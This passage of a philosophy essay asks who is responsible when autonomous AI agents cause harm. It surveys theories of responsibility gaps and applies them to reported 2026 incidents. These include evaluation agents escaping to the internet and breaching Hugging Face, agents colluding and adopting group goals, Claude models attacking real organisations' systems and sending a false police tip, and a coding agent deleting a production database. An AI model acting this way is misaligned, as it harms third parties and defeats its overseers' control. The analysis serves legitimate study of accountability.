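Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides philosophers into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who are concerned about them. Daniel Tigard is in the first group and, like Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, denies that there is a gap.

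Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doesn't go quite so far. He defines a responsibility gap as a case in which a system's autonomy leaves nobody responsible for what it does. He imagines an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle and makes no effort to reduce the risks. Once she sends it out, she can't control it or predict with any precision what it will do, and it injures some bystanders. The vehicle's autonomy doesn't excuse her, and would excuse her even less if she had known the risk was high or had wanted to hurt people.

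So a gap can arise only where everybody took proper care and meant no harm. Königs asks defenders of the gap to describe such a case in which people are blameless because the machine was autonomous, but would have been blameworthy for the same conduct if an ordinary machine had done the damage.

It is hard to think of a case where losing control of an AI in itself leaves no one responsible. If an agent escapes despite a firm's sensible precautions, the firm is excused only in the way it would be for a brake failure. The best candidate is probably the officer in Sparrow's example, but her excuse depends on his doubtful distinction between a machine's choice and a shell's path.

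Königs also thinks that responsibility gaps wouldn't matter much if they did exist. People would still have a reason to be careful, because they would still be blameworthy if they were careless. This answers the most obvious worry, that people would stop taking care.

Marc Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a harmless responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is largely about words. Königs says in a note that if we define a gap as a *problematic* absence of responsibility, his claim becomes that there are no gaps. Champagne accepts that denying gaps outright, as Tigard does, is at least consistent.

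Champagne's more substantial objection is that the concept of negligence doesn't fit a truly autonomous robot, because nobody can foresee or limit what it will do. He compares such a robot to a cartoon revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys who can choose their own direction, and asks whether we would give such guns to the police. Presumably we wouldn't, but that supports Königs's view, because a police chief who issued them anyway would be to blame when a bullet hit a bystander. Champagne himself says we can refrain from releasing such robots and can demand that people who release them be answerable. He also says nobody has built one yet.

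Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have a better reply to Simpson and Müller. If responsibility depends entirely on whether people took reasonable care, we need to know what reasonable care is. We know this fairly well for bridges, but lawyers are still arguing about it for AI. Appealing to tolerance levels therefore restates the problem. In the server case, there is no accepted rule for how often a firm should read its agent's logs.

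This shows that reaching a verdict can be hard even when the facts are known and only one company is involved. But doubt about what the standard is isn't evidence that the firm met it. A firm that removed its only safeguard to save an engineer's wages would fail almost any standard we might adopt.

### Joint responsibility

If a harm has many contributors, perhaps they are responsible for it together. Seumas Miller (2025) applies this idea to autonomous weapons. He holds that only the individuals are responsible, but that they are responsible *jointly*. Unlike List, he doesn't treat a group as an agent over and above its members.

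Miller's example is a drone strike. A soldier on the ground reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone sends back close-up video, analysts confirm that he is burying one, their commander gives the order, and the operator fires. Each intentionally does their part for a shared end that none could achieve alone. So each is individually responsible for that part and jointly responsible with the others for the man's death. Under the organisation's rules, the commander alone may still be officially responsible.

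On this account, nobody can escape responsibility by saying "I only watched the video". It also explains why replacing the analyst with a program doesn't add a responsible party. Miller thinks such a program can produce output that the operator relies on, but can't share an end with her or recognise a moral reason. Those who decide to deploy an unpredictable weapon share responsibility for the harm it does with the designers and manufacturers who know it is unpredictable.

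The account fits the drone crew better than most accidents with AI. The developer and the firm in the server case were not working together on anything that involved the clinic, and each knew something the other didn't. Miller includes joint omissions, but it is less clear that two companies jointly failed to protect a clinic if neither knew that its own failure would matter.

His second proposal, that an organisation can create responsibilities by redesigning its roles, could help. The firm and the developer could agree in advance that a named engineer at each company must exchange information about the agent's faults and the networks it can reach. If either engineer failed to do so, the clinic would know whom to ask. This can prevent future gaps in responsibility, but it can't make anybody responsible for a loss that happened before the role existed.

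### Gaps and diffusion in decision procedures

Some computer scientists use "responsibility gap" for a feature of group decision procedures. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) count an agent, human or artificial, as responsible for an outcome if at some point it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. A procedure has a *gap* if it can produce an outcome for which no single agent is responsible, and it allows *diffusion* of responsibility if it can produce one for which two or more agents are responsible.

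In the earlier example, the clinic's records were safe only if the developer made the agent ask before deleting unfamiliar files and the firm kept an engineer on duty to answer.

If the two companies decide without knowing each other's choice, neither can be certain of saving the records, because the other may let them down. So however the loss comes about, neither company is responsible for it in Naumov and Tao's sense. If the developer decides first and the firm knows what it decided, the gap shrinks:

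| Developer's safeguard | Firm's engineer | Records | Who is responsible for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built | On duty | Safe | No loss |
| Built | Absent | Lost | The firm |
| Not built | On duty | Lost | No one |
| Not built | Absent | Lost | No one |

In the second row, the firm knew that an engineer would be enough, so it could have guaranteed that the records survived. In the last two rows, the firm could no longer save them, and the developer could never have been certain of saving them by itself. If either safeguard alone had been enough, the records would have been lost only when both companies did nothing. That would be a case of diffusion, because both companies would be responsible.

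Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, offer a way to handle the last two rows. The developer could have built its safeguard and so ensured that the firm would be responsible if the records were lost. The developer is therefore responsible for the fact that no one is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility. Third-order responsibility covers failures at the second level, and so on. They prove that when *n* agents each act once, in turn, somebody is always responsible at the *n*th level or below, so two levels are enough for two companies.

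Naumov and Tao's main result is that when everybody knows what has already happened, a procedure has no gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every path to a decision includes a point at which one agent can settle the matter either way. Earlier steps may determine which agent that is. When agents have incomplete information, the gap-free procedures lie between two variants of elected dictatorship. Their *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that avoiding diffusion also requires an elected dictatorship if agents act in turn with full knowledge. With only two agents, one must be a dictator from the start.

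Checking a procedure for these faults can be difficult even with a complete description of it. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, show that both checks belong to classes of problems with no known efficient general method, and that checking for gaps is in the harder class.

But a gap in this formal sense need not be a moral one. Jiang and Naumov discuss American states in which a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if a clemency board and the governor both support clemency. If both refuse and a DNA test later shows that the prisoner was innocent, neither is responsible for the death under the formal definition, because neither could have been certain of preventing it. This is hard to accept as a moral verdict, and Jiang and Naumov acknowledge that one could hold both responsible because each did something that guaranteed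 the execution. The same reasoning applies to the developer that left out its safeguard.

The definition comes from the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise, which Harry Frankfurt stated in a 1969 paper to attack it. The computer scientists make the principle more demanding by requiring that doing otherwise would have been *certain* to work. Few precautions are certain to work, yet we blame people for neglecting them.

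The results are more useful for designing procedures. A firm that wants exactly one person to answer for each deletion has to give somebody the power to decide whether it happens. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studies diffusion of responsibility in a different sense, as a cause of misbehaviour in teams of AI agents, and similarly recommends giving a single agent authority over the outcome.

### An impossibility theorem

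Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove that some groups of humans and AI agents can't satisfy four conditions on accountability together. They give each member of the group a share of the responsibility for an outcome, and require the following:

- **Attributability:** only members who had a causal effect on the outcome get a share.
- **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could predict the outcome.
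- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member's share reaches some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies when humans and AI agents influence each other in a loop, as when a physician reviews an AI's recommendations and sends back corrections. Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of following humans and acting on its own, and that the loop settles into one stable pattern. They also assume that members have some ability to predict an outcome if and only if they have some effect on it.

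They then measure each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the proportion of its behaviour that falls outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. If Λ is the lowest result for any AI agent in the loop, nobody in the loop can predict certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. For a loop with N members, the shares can therefore add up to at most

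N × (1 − Λ)

This is less than 1 whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/N, in which case no division of responsibility satisfies all the conditions. In a hypothetical trading system with a loop of three, the limit is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, the shares add up to at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility can't be assigned to anyone. A hypothetical medical system with Λ at 0.175 is far below the limit. Where humans review an AI's output and nothing flows back to the AI, the theorem doesn't apply, however autonomous the AI is. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they say the tests confirm only that the model is internally consistent, not that it describes real deployments.

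The trouble lies in the conditions. Completeness treats responsibility as a fixed total to divide up, which is the pie fallacy again. The foreseeability bound has a stranger consequence. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins it, and fires at a stranger, who dies. He could predict the death with a probability of only 1/6, so his share can't exceed 1/6. If nobody else contributed, five-sixths of the responsibility is left over. There is no AI in this story and no loop, and the man is plainly responsible for the death. (Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof that accountability is always possible below their limit assumes that the contributors' probabilities add up to at least 1, which rules out such cases.)

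The theorem is about the design of rules that divide a fixed total among individuals and cap each share by what that individual could foresee. It is not about who is morally responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if a rule requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. They also mention joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. The theorem matters to a regulator who wants to assign every company a percentage, but the clinic can complain about both companies without assigning a percentage to either.

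### The nearest human

An organisation might try to fill a responsibility gap by naming a human supervisor. Tibebu and Shemtaga find that this makes the shares of responsibility add up, but violates both attributability and the foreseeability bound if the supervisor has no effect on the outcome. This part of their argument doesn't depend on treating responsibility as a fixed total, because a person who can't affect or foresee a harm fails the control and knowledge conditions whatever their job title.

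Blame often falls on such people anyway. Madeleine Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, an operator absorbs the blame for a failure she could not have prevented, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms for disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that blame tends to land on the operator nearest the system unless an organisation makes people accountable by role. Longo adds that operators may keep their formal responsibility while losing any practical chance to interrupt the system or disagree with it. Operators may also blame themselves. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of research on human-AI teams, describes a tendency for operators to take the blame for failures personally but share the credit for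 successes.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* claims that AI concentrates human responsibility instead of diffusing it. Sarma holds designers responsible for a system's architecture, deployers for the setting in which they use it, and operators for verifying what it does. The first two seem right, but the third is a difficulty for the claim, because an operator can be responsible only for checks she is able to make. If the agent deletes a million files in a second, or her screen labels the clinic's records as stale copies, the engineer on shift is not at fault. If the firm knew that she couldn't supervise the agent and put her there so that somebody would be on duty, the firm is more to blame.

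Difficulty in assigning blame therefore doesn't support the human half of the shift claim. To show that no human is responsible for the clinic's loss, we would have to thoroughly investigate everyone involved and find that each has a good excuse. An investigation that fails to identify who is responsible doesn't show this. Someone may even be to blame for that failure, since the firm decided how much its agent would record and how long to keep the logs.

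Failing to identify the responsible person also gives no reason to think that responsibility has passed to the machine. An unsolved murder doesn't make the knife responsible, and a firm's poor logs don't affect whether the agent can recognise a moral reason.

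## At what point an AI's acts stop being its operators' responsibility

Even if the clinic has complete logs and knows who did what, the firm could accept that it was responsible for the agent in the first week but deny that it still was several months later. Causation can't settle this, because the firm still contributed to the harm, however much time has passed. The arguments of Matthias, Sparrow and their critics suggest five points at which the firm's responsibility might end.

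### Five possible cut-offs

The earliest possible cut-off is the point at which nobody can predict in detail what the agent will do. Matthias excuses people at this point because they can't steer what they can't predict. But a man who throws a lit firework into a crowded shop is responsible for the injuries even though he can't predict whom it will burn. Agents built on language models are also unpredictable in this way from the first day, so under this cut-off firms would never be responsible for anything such agents did.

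A later cut-off is the point where even the *kind* of harm is unforeseeable. This is more plausible, because people can guard against a kind of harm without knowing the details, but not against something they have no reason to think of. Ignorance can be a person's own fault, though. A factory owner who pours an untested chemical into a river may not know whether it will harm fish, crops or children, but only because they never tested it.

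The point at which operators stop being responsible for an AI's acts therefore has to depend on what they should have foreseen, which changes as people learn more. *AI Agents & Liability* (2024) proposes using research on the autonomy, complexity and adaptability of AI systems to work out which harms are legally foreseeable.

Operators can still be responsible for what an AI does after their last chance to intervene has passed. Someone who rolls a boulder down a hill towards a village can't stop it once it is moving, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But he is still responsible for the houses it hits, because he had a duty not to push it.

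Another possible cut-off is when an AI agent acts on a goal nobody gave it. If a firm's agent abandons server maintenance and starts committing fraud, the fraud looks much less like the firm's doing, for the same reason that a third party's free and informed act can break a chain of causation. But if a trainer rewards guard dogs for aggression and one of them chases cyclists, his training is a large part of the reason, even though he never wanted that. Developers also shape an AI's goals through training without choosing every goal that results.

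It can also be hard to tell a new goal from a new means to an old one. An agent whose job is to keep machines running might start earning money to pay for them. We could describe earning money as a new goal or as another way of keeping the machines running.

The latest cut-off is the point at which reasonable efforts to recover the agent have failed. By then the firm has done everything anyone could ask of it since the escape, but this excuses it only if it was also careful beforehand. A camper who carelessly starts a forest fire is still to blame if it destroys a village, even if he spent two days fighting the fire.

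### OpenAI's models in Hugging Face's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could attack software when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had left off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI meant to keep the agents cut off from the internet, but they got online and searched other companies' systems for the test's answers.

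Nobody at OpenAI seems to have predicted this sequence of events. The kind of harm was much easier to foresee, because OpenAI had told the agents to break into software, and none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The company also had warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The company opened a security incident on 5 July after the agents caused an outage. But the leaders handling it didn't understand the significance of the messages, and the tests resumed after repairs.

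OpenAI could therefore have stopped the agents in late May or early July. It had monitors that checked models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that the monitors it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI identified the source on 20 July. For several days, only Hugging Face knew it had an intruder to stop. A rule that assigned responsibility to whoever had the last real chance to intervene would therefore have made Hugging Face responsible for an attack on itself.

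The best evidence in this case for a point where the operators' responsibility ended is that some agents took up the goal of helping a group of agents, which nobody at OpenAI had given them. OpenAI found that agents adopted goals from one another, and that some stopped working on their own tasks to gain access for the group. One wrote that it should not harm real systems, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. Others refused to take part.

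But OpenAI had trained the models and designed the test, and it found that training had rewarded similar cheating. Unauthorised communication had also become more common during a training run. So the company is much more like the dog trainer than like someone whose employee secretly takes up burglary.

OpenAI accepted that the incident "should never have occurred" and that its poor response to early warnings contributed to it. It paused some training and changed its monitoring rules. It also said that "no human directed" the agents' actions, which is compatible with accepting responsibility for them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent. A lack of malice rules out the worst kind of blame, but OpenAI can still be blamed for carelessness.

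### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own security tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January.

An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because the two companies had misunderstood each other. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January. Claude Opus 4.7 later took data from a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into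 another company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the internet connection, so neither could have predicted these particular attacks. But anyone who asks a program to break into computers should check that it can reach only its intended targets. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs during the tests could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. There was time to notice, because the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

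In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In September, it withdrew this judgement and said it now thought the models had tended to misread evidence that their targets were real (biased reasoning) and been willing to cause harm to finish a task (recklessness). Even the research model's decision to stop may have been due to chance, since it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the case from earlier points.

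The new, harsher judgement of the models' behaviour weakens one of Anthropic's excuses rather than making the company less responsible. If the models had merely believed a false prompt, the main mistake would have been the open connection. But Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both tendencies in earlier models, so it had some reason to expect them. Its main remaining excuse is that its tests before release hadn't revealed misbehaviour this severe.

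The cut-off for new goals doesn't apply, because Anthropic found that the models never pursued anything beyond the exercises it had given them. Anthropic promised to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", while noting that many factors had contributed. It accepted the work of putting things right without deciding who was to blame.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. The institute knew about the connection, so any excuse would have to be based on the precautions it took.

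### A false police tip and a deleted database

Anthropic also had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip about someone it claimed to have seen nearby. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

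A model told to perform tasks on web pages will probably fill in some forms, because many pages contain them, even though nobody could have predicted that it would find this particular page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as explaining that it had forbidden purchases, logins and destructive submissions, among other things, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Anthropic could therefore have prevented the false tip by forbidding form submissions before the test began, or by running the test on copies of websites.

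Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The company said it would change its training and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Both assessments seem fair. The tip did little damage, but only because of a spam filter that Anthropic had nothing to do with.

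The fourth case closely resembles the server case. In late April, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides booking software to car rental businesses. The recent backups were also lost, and the deletion took about nine seconds. PocketOS had deployed the agent, Cursor had supplied it, Anthropic had made its underlying model, and Railway, a cloud company, stored the data.

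PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules. But *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the agent's working environment also contained a credential that could delete live data, and that Railway's platform didn't ask anyone to confirm the deletion. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, PocketOS hadn't realised what the credential allowed. A coding agent deleting the wrong thing is a familiar risk, though, and PocketOS could have checked what the credential allowed before an agent could use it. Once the deletion started, no human had time to stop it.

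In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, blames the agent, Railway and an industry that he thinks markets AI safety faster than it delivers it. He may well be right about all of them. But the car rental businesses had chosen PocketOS, not its suppliers, so they could reasonably turn to PocketOS first. The agent's "confession" was a list of the principles it had violated, and it didn't change what anyone owed those businesses.

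None of the four cases supports ending the operators' responsibility before the harm occurs. In all of them the companies could no longer predict in detail what their agents would do, and in some the last chance to intervene had passed, but each harm was of a kind that somebody should have guarded against. These may be unusually easy cases, because the companies could still find out what had happened and stop the agents. An agent that runs for a year where nobody can find it would be a harder case.

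### Duties that outlast control

Operators can lose control of an agent in a second, for example when it copies itself onto a machine they can't reach. Their blame for what it does next is unlikely to end so abruptly, because it depends partly on how foreseeable the harm was and how much their choices contributed to it, and both are matters of degree. The agent's first mistake after escaping will probably resemble the mistakes it made before. But as it collects notes, meets other agents and moves into new surroundings, its behaviour may depend less and less on its operators' decisions.

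The law often needs a sharper line than this. The European policy organisation interface points to the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from a car's occupant to its manufacturer or software developer once the car reaches a certain level of autonomy. Liability shifts suddenly at that point, but from one human party to another rather than to the car.

Responsibility can also increase after control ends. A zookeeper whose tiger escapes through no fault of his own may be unable to catch it, but he knows that it is loose and roughly where it went. If he tells nobody and the tiger kills someone in the next village, he is to blame for keeping silent.

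The operators of an escaped agent often have similar knowledge. They may know which passwords it holds, what its traces look like and which networks it can reach. So they can warn people, search for the agent and for harm it has done, and help repair the damage, all without being able to control it. In 2026 the companies did most of these things, but sometimes long after the event:

| Event | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told those affected |
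|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face's systems | From 10 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | From 27 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

A company can take months to find out what its agent did, and then days to warn people. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't know about the tip until 72 days after the model submitted it, when Anthropic found it in its own test logs. The police didn't know until nine days after that. The organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact about the earlier incidents hadn't noticed the intrusions either. A duty to respond to complaints doesn't help victims who don't know they are victims, so somebody has to search the logs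 before anyone complains.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs, missed some, and then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. It would be unreasonable to expect a small firm to search on that scale, but a firm still has a duty to search even when it has produced too many logs to read. This suggests that a firm should not run more agents than it can check.

The duty to warn ends when the people at risk know what they need to know, and the duty to search ends when further searching has little chance of helping. The duty to repair depends more on who is able to help. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that Railway restored the lost data from backups stored elsewhere. A company that can easily undo the damage may have a reason to do so even if it was not at fault, but it can still ask whoever was at fault to pay.

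### How the law answers

Andrew Ferguson chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and he refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports his remarks at an event on 25 September. Ferguson argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He thinks companies use humanlike language about agents to shield themselves from liability.

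Ferguson also said, too simply, that when AI companies have claimed to lose control, the records later showed the system doing what it had been told. The agent at PocketOS broke its written rules, as Brinsa points out, and it seems unlikely that anyone told OpenAI's agents to form a group. But Ferguson's argument doesn't depend on that generalization, because a company can be liable for a tool that does something nobody told it to do, such as a saw whose guard falls off.

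Ferguson's remarks are not law, although the FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He also does not think developers should be held responsible for every harm involving their products. In 2024 he objected to penalising the maker of an AI writing tool merely because customers could use it to deceive people. In Brinsa's reading, Ferguson cares about what a company directed, knew and controlled.

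Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). They therefore can't defend themselves by claiming that responsibility passed to the machine. Victims can still lose, because they must prove the rest of their case.

*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court took a similar view of Google's AI search summaries. The court held Google liable for false statements in the summaries, even though users could have checked the answers, because the summaries were an expression of the company's own business activities.

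Most American claims will probably depend on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says that courts are unlikely to make AI developers pay regardless of fault under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system, which is difficult while standards of care are still developing. The law firm FKKS also expects claims that sellers failed to warn customers about the risks of letting agents act alone.

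Product liability can also make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof of carelessness. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, notes that it is unsettled whether an AI model counts as a product or a service. But in the EU, a revised directive brings AI systems under strict product liability from 9 December 2026, according to agentliability.co, a website on the subject.

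Lawyers disagree about how much liability law needs to change. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that AI disrupts it less than people assume. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for reforms that would make AI companies liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that essential gaps remain, especially for the developers of AI models.

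The PocketOS case shows how such a gap can arise. A car rental business that lost bookings has a contract with PocketOS, but probably none with Anthropic. Its most direct claim is therefore against PocketOS, even if the model was partly at fault, and PocketOS is a small company that could go bankrupt. PocketOS might try to recover the money from its suppliers, but its success would depend on its contracts with them.

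Another gap is in American hacking law. Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm, who said that these laws fit AI agents badly because they require a person to access a computer intentionally. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, there would have been an obvious suspect. But nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the intrusion, and the agents aren't legally persons. The company may still be to blame, but the likely fault is carelessness, and these laws require intention.

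Some scholars are preparing for AI agents that have no owner. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard that draws on medieval English animal law. The proposal sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. Most systems with owners are like pet dogs, but dangerous systems with owners are like pit bulls, which need closer regulation. Harmless systems without owners are like foxes, which people mostly tolerated. Dangerous systems that nobody controls are like wolves, which people hunted down.

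The Hugging Face incident, which Farrar presents as a version of the wolf scenario, fits the pit bull category better because the agents had an obvious owner, which identified them within days and shut them down. Calling such agents wolves too early would excuse their owner from responsibility.

### Liability without blame

Suppose a court finds that everyone at the firm and the developer took every reasonable precaution in the server case. The clinic still bears the cost of the lost records unless someone else pays. The firm chose to run the agent and profits from it. It can also insure against the agent's mistakes and include the cost in its prices. These are reasons to make the firm pay even if nobody behaved badly.

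They also don't disappear when the firm loses control. If liability stopped at that point, firms would have a reason to give up control early, and the most carefully supervised agents would be the most expensive to run. This is probably the best argument against using any of the first four cut-offs to limit liability, because a firm could reach each of them sooner by supervising less, testing less or giving its agents more freedom.

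The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes that whoever runs a model should be liable for what it does, even if anyone can download the model. The post argues that this would encourage companies to invest in safety. It would do so where companies can reduce the risk. Making a firm pay for harm it couldn't have prevented won't make it more careful, though it may lead the firm to run fewer agents.

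The post would extend this to criminal liability, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* also proposes some strict criminal offences for developers and users. Criminal liability without fault is harder to defend because a conviction normally implies that the firm did wrong, whereas an order to compensate a clinic need not. Convicting a firm to create a good incentive when nobody was at fault would make that implication false, and a compensation scheme could provide much the same incentive without it.

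Someone can also be to blame without being liable for much. Even if Anthropic was careless in sending a model to random websites, the false tip caused the police little harm that a court could easily value in money. A murder victim's family could still reasonably be angry about the tip.

### The server case, month by month

To apply the cut-offs to the out-of-reach version of the server case, suppose that the firm installed an off switch, restricted the agent's access and tested both, and that the following happened:

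| Month | What happens | Cut-off reached |
|---|---|---|
| January | The firm starts the agent | Nobody can predict its behaviour in detail |
| February | It copies itself onto machines the firm can't reach | The last chance to stop it passes |
| March | An engineer discovers the copy in the logs, and the firm starts a search | None |
| May | The search fails | Reasonable efforts to recover it have failed |
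| June | It deletes the clinic's records as stale copies | None |
| September | It starts selling stolen files to pay for its machines | Perhaps a goal nobody gave it |
| December | It commits fraud for other agents it has met | A goal nobody gave it, and perhaps an unforeseeable kind of harm |

By June, three of the five cut-offs have passed, but the deletion is the kind of harm anyone would expect from this agent, and the agent is still pursuing the firm's goal. If the firm took adequate precautions in January, it isn't to blame for the escape. It still has to answer to the clinic, as the careful lorry driver has to answer to the child's family, and a court might reasonably make it pay.

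Whether the firm is to *blame* for the loss probably depends most on what it did in March, when the engineer knew that the agent had escaped, that it deleted files it took for old copies, and that the firm's network connected to the clinic's. The firm could have changed the shared passwords and told the clinic to make a backup. If it did, and the clinic ignored the warning, the firm has a strong defence. If it kept quiet to protect its reputation, it is to blame for the lost records even though it had already lost control of the agent. The weeks between the escape and its discovery matter too, because a firm that checked its logs daily might have found the copy when it was easier to trace.

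The sale of stolen files in September is harder to judge. The agent is still trying to keep machines running, so its old goal explains the sales quite well. But the firm's precautions concerned deletion, and the firm may have had little reason to expect theft. By then the firm is less responsible, though still partly so, and it ought to tell investigators what it knows about how the agent behaves.

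By December, the firm may be neither blameworthy nor even answerable for the fraud. Kiener's condition requires that the firm had an obligation to guard against fraud, and a firm that deployed a maintenance agent may never have had one. But this depends on when it deployed the agent. After OpenAI reported in August 2026 that agents had adopted goals from one another, a firm that released a similar agent would find it much harder to say that nobody could have imagined this.

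If the firm deliberately put the agent on machines that the firm could never shut down, a failed search in May would not excuse the firm, just as the camper's efforts do not excuse him. If the agent's only owner died in February, there may be nobody left who knows there is an agent to search for. The developer might still recognise the agent's traces if someone reported them, and would then be the only party able to warn the clinic.

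## Is a harm for which no one is responsible still a wrong?

We can change the server case so that nobody is to blame. Suppose the agent escaped despite every sensible precaution, reached the clinic before the firm's warning did, and can't recognise moral reasons. Is the patients' loss then a wrong, an accident or a misfortune?

People can do wrong without being to blame, so the lack of blame doesn't settle whether a harm is a wrong. A traveller who takes home a stranger's suitcase because it looks like hers has an excellent excuse, but she still had no right to take it. Scheutz and Malle, who study how people judge robots, measure wrongness and blame separately. They cite the view that someone in a moral dilemma may act wrongly and still not deserve blame. Unlike the traveller, though, the program that deleted the records is not a moral agent.

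### Can something without duties violate a right?

*Autonomised harming* (Eggert 2023) discusses cars and weapons whose algorithms decide whether and whom to harm. On the usual view, violating a right means breaching a duty. The patients have a right that others not destroy their records, and others have a matching duty. A system that can't understand duties doesn't have any, so it can't breach one. If no human breached a duty either, it seems nobody violated the patients' rights, even though they lost the records those rights protect.

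Eggert considers three solutions and finds none satisfying. One is to treat such harms as bad luck, like a lightning strike or a shark attack. She replies that being hit by a self-driving car is different from being hit by a trolley that the wind set rolling, though it also differs from being hit by a reckless driver. She thinks people's rights should still matter when somebody has automated the decision.

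Judith Jarvis Thomson said that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. Jeff McMahan objected that a falling boulder and a charging tiger can't violate rights because they aren't subject to moral constraints.

Engineers could instead build systems that behave *as though* they had duties. Eggert calls this the "moral room" approach, after John Searle's thought experiment about someone who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book without understanding the language. Such a system would not understand its rules as duties. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about a machine that avoids killing only because killing carries an enormous penalty. If the machine kills someone anyway, it has malfunctioned rather than failed in a duty.

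Eggert's objection to the bad luck view is convincing when somebody was careless with the car, but less so when everyone did what they should, because the machine, like the wind, does not violate the patients' rights. The firm still has to answer for the deletion, whereas nobody has to answer for a flood, so the loss is an accident. If the agent later does things that nobody had an obligation to guard against, the harm is closer to a misfortune.

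### Should machines that can't do wrong ignore rights?

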